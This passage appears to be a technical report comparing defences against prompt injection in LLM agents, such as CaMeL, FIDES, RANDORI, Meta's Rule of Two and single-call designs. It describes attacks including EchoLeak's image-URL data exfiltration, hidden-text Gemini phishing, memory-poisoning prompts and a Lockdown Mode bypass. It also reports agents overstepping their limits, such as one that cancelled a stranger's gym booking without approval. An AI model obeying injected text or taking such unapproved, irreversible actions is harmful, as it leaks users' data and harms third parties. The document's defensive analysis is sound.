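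send_mail(to = LIND_ADDRESS, body = text)
```

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the tools' results. The program can contain branches, such as reading Friday's appointments if Thursday is full. Outside text can influence which branch runs, but it can't add a new one.

CaMeL also runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call. This closes the gap in the dual-model pattern. In an example from *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), an attacker changes a recipient's address in retrieved text, and CaMeL blocks the unauthorised transfer of data.

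The same checks can block legitimate actions. In the program above, the text of the reply to Lind depends on the user's private calendar. If the policy lets only the user read the calendar, CaMeL will block the reply unless the user approves an exception or the developer relaxes the policy.

Estimates vary on how much these designs reduce an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, say that designs of this kind reduce task completion by up to 30%. In an adapted version run for *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

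In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 32 of the 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on, so the checks accounted for many of the failures. They made little difference to security in this test, where one of 240 completed attack runs succeeded with the checks off and none of 231 did with them on. In the one successful attack, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's text determined the action. Attacks designed to beat CaMeL might succeed more often.

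Using a fixed program can reduce the number of tasks completed, even without policy checks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL, which uses this design, on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test of agents that manage industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. Sometimes a tool returned data for the wrong period and the program continued anyway, so a fixed program can produce wrong results even when it blocks an attack.

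### Later systems that complete more tasks

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced shortly after CaMeL, hides a result from the privileged model only if the result is less trusted than what the context already contains. It can also show the privileged model a very limited answer from a quarantined model. For example, the answer to whether an email asks for a meeting can be restricted to yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an instruction. If the answer is yes, a quarantined model extracts the details and the application creates the calendar event.

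FIDES completed 59% of AgentDojo's office tasks with GPT-4o and policy checks. An ordinary agent completed 75% without the checks and 37% with them. Costa and colleagues left the yes-or-no answers out of this test, so it doesn't show how much those answers would help. They found no genuine successful attack on FIDES with the checks on.

PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, tells the model which policies apply so that it can look for a plan that complies with them. It completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human approval, and reduced the number of approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of outside text. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user vouches for the email once instead of approving ten actions, but one careless approval then lets text in the email determine every action that follows.

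Garby and colleagues' own agent, RANDORI, lets the model practise on simulated data before its program runs on the real data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The comparison somewhat favours RANDORI because RANDORI enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Its programs can also declare in advance that certain outside data may determine an action. Without this option, completed runs with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 36 to 30.

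Other systems keep the ordinary agent loop and check each action more strictly. *SecureClaw* reports that its system completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, about twice as many as its version of CaMeL, though it didn't stop every attack. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, have the model write its actions in the programming language Scala. The compiler checks the code before it runs and rejects any program that could leak data marked as classified. They report no significant loss in task performance. But outside text can still influence which of the permitted actions the agent takes, so this design doesn't fully meet Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle.

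Much of the improvement therefore comes from giving outside text a little more influence, through a yes-or-no answer, a file the user has vouched for or an ordinary loop with checks. Better models also help, because they write better plans. But some tasks, such as paying whatever bill a file contains, can't be done without trusting the file.

### Where the guarantees can fail

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's data tracking misses some private information. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an account balance is high. If the balance is low, the value stays "no", and CaMeL still treats it as public even though it reveals that the balance is low. RANDORI runs on an interpreter with computer-checked proofs that rule out this kind of leak.

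Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to summarize job applications from a database and send the summary to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents handled the data correctly, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by passing outside data separately from the instructions.

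They then compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the fix. The rate without CaMeL varied widely by model. It was 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. For the best models, the case for such designs depends mainly on stronger attacks that this test doesn't include.

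### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". A new session starts with an empty context, so it no longer contains instructions from earlier sessions.

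The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta from data theft to any harmful change. An email assistant can satisfy it by processing only emails from trusted senders, by working without access to private data, or by sending new emails only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Accepting only trusted senders is a weak safeguard in the supplier example, because an attacker who takes over Lind's account can write from her address. An agent can sometimes switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it might read the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems.

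Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter much, such as those in a sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

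The reply answers the objection only if developers interpret B broadly. An agent that reads strangers' comments and posts replies from a company's public account handles no private data, but an attacker could make it publish something damaging. Developers therefore have to count the account as a sensitive system, which means the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. A developer who takes B to mean only private data could wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't need it.

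Meta warns that an agent can satisfy the rule and still make mistakes, hold excessive permissions or give the user false information that an attacker has planted. A user may also approve a warning without reading it. The rule doesn't suit some useful products, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. CaMeL may offer a way around this, even when it has all three properties, because its policy checks might count as reliable validation if the developer has set them up correctly.

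| Design | What it prevents | What outside text can still change | What the product gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Tool results influencing any action | Nothing, unless the user pastes it in | Answers and actions based on what the tools find |
| Plan then execute | New actions, and new recipients if the plan names them | The message and any arguments left open | Changing course after a surprising result |
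| Map-reduce | One document affecting how the model reads another | The answer for its own document | Free-text results and comparisons between documents |
| Dual model | Untrusted text reaching the model that has tools | Drafts and extracted values, such as an address | Choosing steps based on what a text says |
| Code then execute, as in CaMeL | New actions, and data transfers that the policy forbids | The wording, and which prepared branch runs | Steps nobody foresaw, and honest actions that the policy blocks |
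| Context minimisation | Pasted instructions directly affecting the final answer | The search terms, and the answer if the results contain an injection | Details of the user's original request |
| Agents Rule of Two | Unsupervised agents with all three risky properties | What the agent tells the user, and lower-risk actions | Unattended work that needs all three |

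## What does a limit to single calls started by the user prevent, and what does it leave open?

A product can avoid most of the harm agents do by showing the model's output only on the user's screen. The email assistant would draft a reply to Marta Lind when the user pressed a button, and the user would do everything else. This limit holds however badly the model behaves, as long as the rest of the application contains no way around it. It doesn't stop the model from giving a bad answer or the user from acting on one.

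### Four conditions

A strict version of the limit has four conditions:

- The user starts each call with a deliberate act, such as pressing "draft reply".
- No tools run during the call, including those on the provider's servers.
- The output goes only to the user.
- No output starts another call.

Under these conditions, the application can still prepare the context. Ordinary code may fetch the email thread and Thursday's appointments by a fixed rule, because the model doesn't choose what to fetch. The user may also ask a follow-up question, which starts a new call with the earlier conversation in its context. An action selector falls just outside the definition, because its output makes the application run an action.

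A user can start a call with a click without seeing the prompt it sends. Microsoft (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant and runs a prompt written by the website's owner. The prompts contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses promoting themselves. For a click to count as the user's request, the application has to show the whole prompt and wait for the user to send it.

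### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose the email assistant meets all four conditions, and its developer then drops the rule that the user starts each call, so a draft appears whenever an email arrives. The user still has to send each draft, but anyone who knows the user's address can now make the application call the model as often as they like, at the developer's expense. Each email also gives an attacker a new chance to attempt prompt injection, even if the user would not have wanted a draft.

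Automatic starts are much more dangerous when the model also has tools. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, sorted problem reports with a workflow that ran a Claude coding session whenever certain events occurred. An attack that began with a prompt injection eventually installed OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

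Suppose the user still presses the button, but the request includes the four email tools. Even without a loop, hidden text in Lind's email could make the model request send_mail with a stranger's address.

A provider's own tools can also let data out, since the model can put private text into a search term or a page address. A tool that runs code in an isolated environment can leak data if the isolation fails. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a hidden path to the internet from the environment in which ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could have caused ChatGPT to send out the user's messages and uploaded files through this path. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and there is no evidence that attackers used it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

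Without the rule that output goes only to the user, the application could email each draft to Lind as soon as the model returned it, even if the user pressed the button, the request contained no tools and the application made only one call. If the draft proposed Thursday at three, during the site visit, Lind would get the wrong time before the user had read the draft. The rule also prevents the application from sending output to a shared channel, where colleagues might mistake the draft for the user's decision, or to a program that deletes any email the model labels as spam.

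Finally, the developer could let one output start another call. The application might pass each draft to a second call that checks its tone, and have the model rewrite it until the check passes. This is the mildest of the four changes because the text still goes only to the user, but the user sees only the last version. If the first draft has the wrong date, later calls may improve the wording and leave the date wrong. An instruction hidden in Lind's email could also get into the draft and reach calls that never include the email. A draft that keeps failing the check would add costs until something stopped it. If the developer sets the number of calls at two, the cost is limited again and the user misses only one step.

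### What the conditions guarantee

Together, the conditions give four guarantees, each of which depends on two of them:

| Guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The call has no direct side effects | No tools run, and the output goes only to the user |
| Each request has a maximum cost | No tools run, and no output starts another call |
| Unseen steps don't accumulate | No tools run, and no output starts another call |
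| A person comes between the output and any action | No tools run, and the output goes only to the user |

The rule that the user starts each call limits how many requests there are, and prevents outsiders from adding to them.

The maximum cost of a request is easy to calculate. If the application sends at most I input tokens and allows at most O output tokens, including any reasoning, the request costs at most I × p + O × q, where p and q are the prices per input and output token. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens cost $0.16, so a user who presses the button 50 times in a day can cost the developer at most $8. Capping an agent's rounds also limits its cost, but the cap has to be high enough for the longest task the agent should complete.

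Single calls let the user check the model's output after every step. Twenty single calls would contain as many errors on average as 20 steps by an agent, but the user could correct each error before it affected the next call. Someone who pastes each answer into the next request without reading it recreates the agent loop by hand and loses this advantage.

These guarantees don't depend on how the model behaves. The application displays whatever text the model returns, whether that is a good draft, a wrong date, text dictated by an attacker or a correctly formatted request to run send_mail. If every attack succeeded, the drafts would be useless, but the application still wouldn't send any of them.

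Microsoft (2025) calls this kind of protection deterministic, meaning it guarantees that a particular attack will fail even though the model is unpredictable. A probabilistic defence, such as a classifier or an instruction never to send email, only makes the attack less likely to succeed. Microsoft uses both kinds, and tries to design its products so that a successful injection causes no security harm.

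A deterministic guarantee can still fail if the application has a bug, such as one that runs part of the output instead of displaying it. But programmers can fix such a bug and test the fix, whereas nobody can yet remove a model's susceptibility to injection in the same way.

### Bad answers, and users who act on them

A single call can return an answer that an attacker has shaped. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an email with instructions in white text on a white background. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Google's Gemini added a warning to the summary that looked like a security alert from Google. The attack needed no loop and no action by the model, because it relied on the reader to do what the alert said.

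In the supplier example, a hidden passage could make the draft accept a higher price. A user who reads the draft will probably notice the higher price but may well miss a changed digit in a bank account number. The draft can also be wrong without any attack, for instance if the user forgot to paste in their free times.

The limit gives a person the chance to check the output, but they may not take it. Microsoft warns in its account of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that users don't always verify what an assistant recommends. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, most approved a dangerous command, which is a reason to take that warning seriously. Sending a draft takes more effort than clicking "allow", though, because the user has to copy the text, choose the recipient and press send, and could notice a mistake at each step. A button that fills in the address and inserts the text saves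 the user time but removes some of those chances to notice a mistake.

Code that the user copies and runs can do as much damage as an agent. Suppose the user asks how to free up space in an old mail archive and pastes the suggested one-line command into a terminal. The command runs with all the user's permissions and usually without a sandbox. If it deletes the wrong folder, the damage may be worse than if an agent had run it in a well-designed sandbox. A single-call product may therefore be less safe than it seems for someone who can't read code.

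Some information is dangerous in itself. A model needs no tools to explain how to make a poison or write a convincing fraudulent letter. Developers have to deal with such requests through training and filters, whether or not the product includes an agent.

A bad answer can also affect later calls if the product has a memory. Microsoft says many assistants now save facts and instructions from one conversation and use them in others. In its invented example, a finance director clicks a "Summarize with AI" button that plants a company's instruction in the assistant's memory. Weeks later, the director asks the assistant to compare cloud providers, and it recommends that company. Such a product could meet all four conditions, since the user started both calls and neither call's output started the other. The developer can prevent this by leaving out memory, or by saving only what the user has written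 and can inspect.

### How displaying an answer can leak data

Displaying text is harmless only if the interface doesn't load anything the text refers to. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser loading an image sends the image's full address to a server, and that address can contain other information. If an injection makes the model write an image address with private text in it, whoever runs the server can read that text when the image loads. The user doesn't have to click anything and may notice only a broken picture. An ordinary link leaks data in the same way, but only when someone opens it.

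In messaging apps, a link can leak data even if nobody clicks it. Slack and Telegram request a link's address as soon as the message appears so that they can show a preview. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that an assistant using such an app can therefore leak data as soon as it replies. Willison (2024) notes that an application that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages.

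*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw of the same name in Microsoft 365 Copilot that shows how serious such a leak could be. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like normal business but contains instructions for the model. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about their work, its retrieval system adds the email to the context along with confidential company material. The model follows the instructions and puts some of that material into the address of an image in its answer, and the interface loads the image.

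Copilot could not send email by itself, and the attack required no agent loop. The user had started the call by asking a question. The condition that output goes only to the user failed, because the interface passed part of the answer to an outside server. Microsoft had a filter for injections, another for links, and a browser policy that allowed images only from approved sites. The attack got past all three. It got past the browser policy because an approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other sites.

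The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and said it knew of no case where the flaw had been used against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection stealing data from a production AI system. That is debatable, because EchoLeak was itself a demonstration by researchers, and there had been earlier ones. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes a 2023 report to OpenAI of a ChatGPT leak that also needed no click. Microsoft responded to the same problem in Bing Chat in May 2023 with a browser policy that generally prevented images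 from loading. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that hid data from the user's inbox in a clickable link. Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in its business assistant by no longer displaying links.

Removing agents would have stopped some related attacks but not EchoLeak. In ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent look for private data in the user's inbox and visit a web address containing that data. A product without the agent couldn't be attacked this way. To stop EchoLeak, Microsoft had to change what the interface would load or what the retrieval system would put in the context. If the context had contained only the attacker's email and the user's question, EchoLeak could have stolen little.

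A list of trusted sites is a weak defence, because a trusted site may forward a request to another one. OpenAI adds that strict lists cause frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them. It instead lets ChatGPT load an address automatically only if that exact address already appears in an independent index of the public web, since such an address is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. A single-call product can more simply display every answer as plain text. This removes pictures and clickable links, but an email draft rarely needs them.

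### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI applies some of the same reasoning in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT. It launched the setting on 13 February 2026 for business, education and healthcare plans and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that most users don't need it, and gives executives and security teams as examples of those who might. The setting restricts many of the features through which data could leave a conversation, but keeps others, as OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains:

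| Off or limited | Still available |
|---|---|
| Live web browsing | Browsing of stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Deep research and agent mode | Memory |
| Images from the web and in ordinary answers | Image generation and image uploads |
| File downloads by ChatGPT | Analysis of files that the user uploads |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
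| On personal accounts, live access to outside services and write actions that conflict with the protections | In managed workplaces, any apps and actions that the administrator allows |

OpenAI calls the limits deterministic because they don't rely on the model to recognise an attack. When ChatGPT reads only stored pages, browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server never receives the address the model wrote. OpenAI turned some features off completely because it couldn't give a strong guarantee for them.

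Willison (2026) approves of this approach because no AI system evaluates the limits, so an attacker has nothing to persuade. Willison also infers that ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. But The Decoder calls the setting "a band-aid, not a fix for prompt injections". Both assessments are reasonable, since the setting makes it much harder to get data out but leaves the model as easy to manipulate as before.

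OpenAI acknowledges that an instruction hidden in a stored page or an uploaded file can still lead to a wrong answer, and that data may still escape through an enabled app, an unforeseen combination of features or a new technique. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a later example, in which researchers found that a flaw in the way ChatGPT previewed web pages inside an answer allowed content to get around the setting. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

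Lockdown Mode is much looser than a strict single-call design. The model can still use tools, such as browsing stored pages, and with memory on, text from one conversation can affect another. A workplace administrator can allow write actions, although OpenAI advises against any whose effects an attacker might see. Users with personal accounts can also turn the setting off for a single chat, and a manipulated answer could contain a request to do so, a risk that doesn't exist in a product with no tools to turn back on.

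The two designs also have different aims. Lockdown Mode is meant to prevent data theft, and would not stop an administrator-approved app from changing the wrong appointment. The four conditions rule out that mistake too, but the user loses web search and every connected app.

### Other products with similar limits

Proton Scribe, the writing assistant in Proton Mail, comes closest to the single-call design. The user clicks "Help me write", types a prompt, reviews the draft and clicks "Insert" to put it in the email. The user then has to send the email. Scribe can also shorten or proofread a draft the user has written. Proton warns users to check the result because Scribe "may not always have correct details".

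A single call normally sends the whole context to whoever runs the model, and the four conditions don't address this. Scribe can instead run a 3.8-gigabyte model on the user's own computer, so the text never leaves it. This option works only in English and needs fairly capable hardware.

Microsoft applies a similar limit to "Draft with Copilot" in Outlook, where the user has to approve the text and send the email themselves. Microsoft presents this as a protection for cases when it can't sufficiently detect or block an attack, and accepts that it makes the product less convenient. The limit doesn't restrict what Copilot may read before it writes the draft.

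Some search engines require only that the user start the call. Kagi has a rule that AI in its search engine should be "opt-in and on-demand". DuckDuckGo lets users set its AI answers to appear often, sometimes, on demand or never. The default is "sometimes", so an answer can appear when the user only wanted links. On-demand answers let the user control when the model runs, but they still draw on web pages written by strangers.

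### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer with access to the application can test all four conditions. Since the guarantees have to hold for any model output, the reviewer can do much of the testing using a small program in place of the model that returns whatever text the test needs.

To confirm that no tools run, the reviewer records the application's requests to the provider. They should contain no tool definitions, no connections to outside tool servers and no provider-run tools such as web search. Setting the tool choice to "none" also blocks calls, but leaving the definitions out is safer because a later change to that setting would allow calls again. The reviewer then has the stand-in program return a well-formed request to run send_mail. The application should display it as text or report an error.

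The easiest way to find background triggers is to leave the application idle. The reviewer opens a test account, sends it several emails and invitations, and waits a day without using it. The application should make no model calls during that time. Reading the code for scheduled jobs and for functions that run when a message arrives will catch triggers that fire less often, such as a monthly summary. The reviewer should also open a link that contains a ready-made prompt and confirm that the application waits for the user to send it.

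To test the display, the reviewer has the stand-in program return an answer with an image, a link and some web-page code, all pointing to a server the reviewer controls. If the display is inert, that server receives no request when the answer appears. The reviewer should repeat the test everywhere the answer can appear, including phone notifications, chat channels and the email editor where the user inserts the draft. A new feature can make a display fail a test it used to pass, as ChatGPT's page previews did for Lockdown Mode, so developers should run this test before every release.

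The application should give each user action an identifier and log it with the resulting call. A hundred presses of "draft reply" should produce a hundred calls, each with a different identifier. Two calls with the same identifier may mean that one output started another call, or that the application tried again after a network error. Retries are usually harmless, but without a limit they could push the cost above the maximum.

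Anthropic can run its own tools several times within a single request, so the reviewer should check the replies, which list any such steps, as well as count the requests.

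## When should a product leave tools out?

A product should leave out a tool if it would work nearly as well without it, or if a mistake with the tool could be severe, permanent and easy to miss. The decision is harder for tools such as send_mail, which save users a lot of work but can also do serious damage. People disagree about how much a product loses without such tools, and about how much proof of safety a developer needs before adding one.

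### Arguments for holding back

Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest design and to add complexity "only when it demonstrably improves outcomes". A developer following this advice would first build the email assistant as a single call and count how many drafts users can send unchanged, then try a calendar tool and keep it only if that number rises. Anthropic charges by the token and earns more from agents than from single calls, so it has no obvious commercial motive for this advice.

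Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave stricter advice in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the other five, tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out an agent that searches a mailbox full of contracts. The agencies also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

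Later official advice mostly assumes that organisations will use agents anyway. In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told them to work out first how much autonomy a system needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The Centre also said that some agents may only need to make suggestions, according to the news site DIGIT. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October three US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that go wrong.

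The British agency expects agents to bring significant benefits where tasks are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Anthropic instead recommends agents for open-ended problems whose steps nobody can predict. A developer can usually write a fixed workflow for a repetitive, well-understood task, so the tasks that the agencies consider safest for an agent are often the ones that least need one.

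Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They distinguish five levels, which could look like this in the email assistant:

| Level | What the model controls | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | The application displays a draft |
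| Router | Which of the developer's branches runs | The model labels an email "meeting" or "invoice", and code does the rest |
| Tool call | Which function runs, with which arguments | The model requests Thursday's appointments |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | The model searches, reads, checks the calendar and replies |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | The model writes and runs its own mail program |

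"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" objects outright only to the highest level of autonomy, which it defines as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a good sandbox arguably stays below that level. The paper considers how more autonomy would affect 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency, and finds that some, including efficiency, can improve. Its argument about what could go wrong draws on product descriptions, surveys and earlier research, but it doesn't measure how often harm occurs. Its main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems. This supports keeping a person in control where one mistake would be catastrophic, but gives little reason to make someone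 approve every calendar lookup.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. They want researchers to develop a "Scientist AI" instead, which would have intelligence but no goals and very little ability to act. It would estimate how likely an answer is to be true, and people could use it for research or to check what agents propose to do.

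Bengio and colleagues' argument for a Scientist AI has little bearing on whether an email assistant should have read_calendar. A single-call product takes away the model's ability to act, but that doesn't make it a Scientist AI. The model still learned from human writing, and Bengio and colleagues think such models can pick up human goals and deceptive habits. They are also mainly concerned with AI more capable than people, which they think could lead to human extinction.

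### Tool AI and the pressure to act

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for AI that doesn't act. He criticised the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for overlooking the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". In this debate, a "tool" is an AI system that only gives people information, so a model with send_mail would not count as one.

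In Karnofsky's terms, tools and agents both calculate which action would best serve some aim. A tool then explains the result to the user, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Programmers can usually separate calculating an action from carrying it out, so Karnofsky expected that even a very advanced AI could run as a tool and be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe". Some people objected that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that such reckless developers would ignore other safety advice too, so the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

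The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Gwern argues that people want to be at their destination, not to have good directions. A person who has to approve each step also becomes the slowest part of the process. If that person accounts for a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Suppose answering the supplier takes five minutes, three for writing and two for checking the calendar and sending the email. Instant drafts would make the job at most 2.5 times as fast. To save more time, the software has to do some of the checking or sending.

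Gwern also argues that agents give better answers because they can choose what to look at next. An agent can always decide not to act, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool at everything. This holds only if the agent has learned when not to act. Zhang and colleagues' agents hadn't learned this, since they overstepped in about one run in five.

Products have since moved in the direction Gwern predicted. ChatGPT, for example, began as a plain language model and now has an agent mode. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, gives the same explanation as Gwern, that agents make business sense and users want them.

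Karnofsky was right that developers can separate working out an action from carrying it out. The same model can draft text in one product and run commands in another, so whether it serves as a tool or an agent now depends largely on the application. Outlook's drafting feature, for example, still leaves sending the email to the user. Gwern also allowed for this, expecting that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas.

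### How much does leaving tools out cost?

It is easy to overestimate how much usefulness a product loses by leaving tools out. The agent should be compared with the best design without tools, in which ordinary code may already have fetched the email thread and the calendar. In the supplier example, the agent's advantage over that design is that it can find Marta Lind's remark about afternoons in another thread. How much this helps depends on how often the important fact is missing from what the code fetches.

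Users may also switch to a less careful product. *AI agents an extra pair of hands or just extra bother*, from the standards body BSI, mentions growing concern about "shadow AI agents", which people set up without their organisation's approval, but gives no figures. In an Australian case from August 2026, a man named Andrew was tired of booking gym classes and gave the job to OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, OpenClaw was running on Claude, although in April Anthropic had stopped Claude subscribers from using OpenClaw because of the cost. A company that leaves tools out of its product therefore can't prevent people from using agents. But this objection matters only for products whose users want something done, since a person who wants help wording an email has little reason to switch.

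A third objection is that people who carry out a model's suggestions by hand don't necessarily judge them any better than an agent would. Gwern expects users to check less as their trust grows. The objection is convincing for commands that the user can't read, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved an obviously dangerous one. For those users, an agent in a sandbox may be safer than a text box and a terminal. The objection is much less convincing for an email to a supplier, because the user knows what they meant to say.

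Models are also becoming more resistant to prompt injection. They improved so much between May and July 2026 that a tool too risky in the spring may have been acceptable by the autumn. A better model makes harm less frequent, but no less severe when it happens.

### Six questions for each tool

A developer can consider each tool separately by asking six questions. The table answers them for two of the email assistant's tools:

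| Question | read_calendar | send_mail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task need it? | Rarely, since code can fetch the day the email mentions | No, the user can send a draft |
| Whose text will the model read? | The user's, and that of anyone who can send an invitation | Whatever the other tools return, including strangers' emails |
| What is the worst action? | Bringing private appointments into the context | Sending contracts to a stranger |
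| Can it be undone? | Yes, nothing has left the application | No |
| Who bears the loss? | The user | The user, the employer and anyone the contracts mention |
| Would a person notice? | Probably, if the draft gives the wrong time | Perhaps not, if the final reply leaves it out |

A developer can leave out any tool the task doesn't need. For the rest, the worst action a tool allows matters more than the typical one, so the developer should assume that the model will at some point fill in the most harmful arguments the application accepts. If the result would be mild, or someone would notice it in time to undo it, the developer can include the tool. Otherwise, the developer can narrow the tool until its worst action is tolerable, for example by removing the address field from send_mail. If that isn't possible, the developer should leave the tool out.

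The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend that organisations classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. An action should count as reversible only if the undo function works through the route the agent would use. Railway's undo function didn't when PocketOS lost its database.

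It also matters who bears the loss, as the gym case shows. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent reported that, while testing what it could do, it had already cancelled the booking of the person in first place. The gym's system had no check to stop one customer from cancelling another's place. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved the cancellation and that the agent couldn't reverse it. The person who lost their place had never agreed to deal with an agent and was never asked to approve the cancellation.

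After judging each tool separately, the developer has to check whether the tools together form a lethal trifecta. For example, adding a web-fetching tool to an assistant that already has read_mail would complete one.

### An invented example

Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of an agent that deals with its suppliers (the figures are invented). One version can send emails and change orders. It saves $20,000 of staff time a month and causes 10 harms, such as a duplicate order or an agreement to the wrong date. The other is read-only. It saves $16,000 and causes one harm.

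Write access therefore adds $4,000 in savings and nine harms. It pays only if the average harm costs less than $4,000 / 9, or about $444. The table gives the monthly savings minus the cost of the harms:

| Average cost of a harm | With write access | Read-only |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $19,000 | $15,900 |
| $444 | $15,560 | $15,556 |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| $2,500 | −$5,000 | $13,500 |

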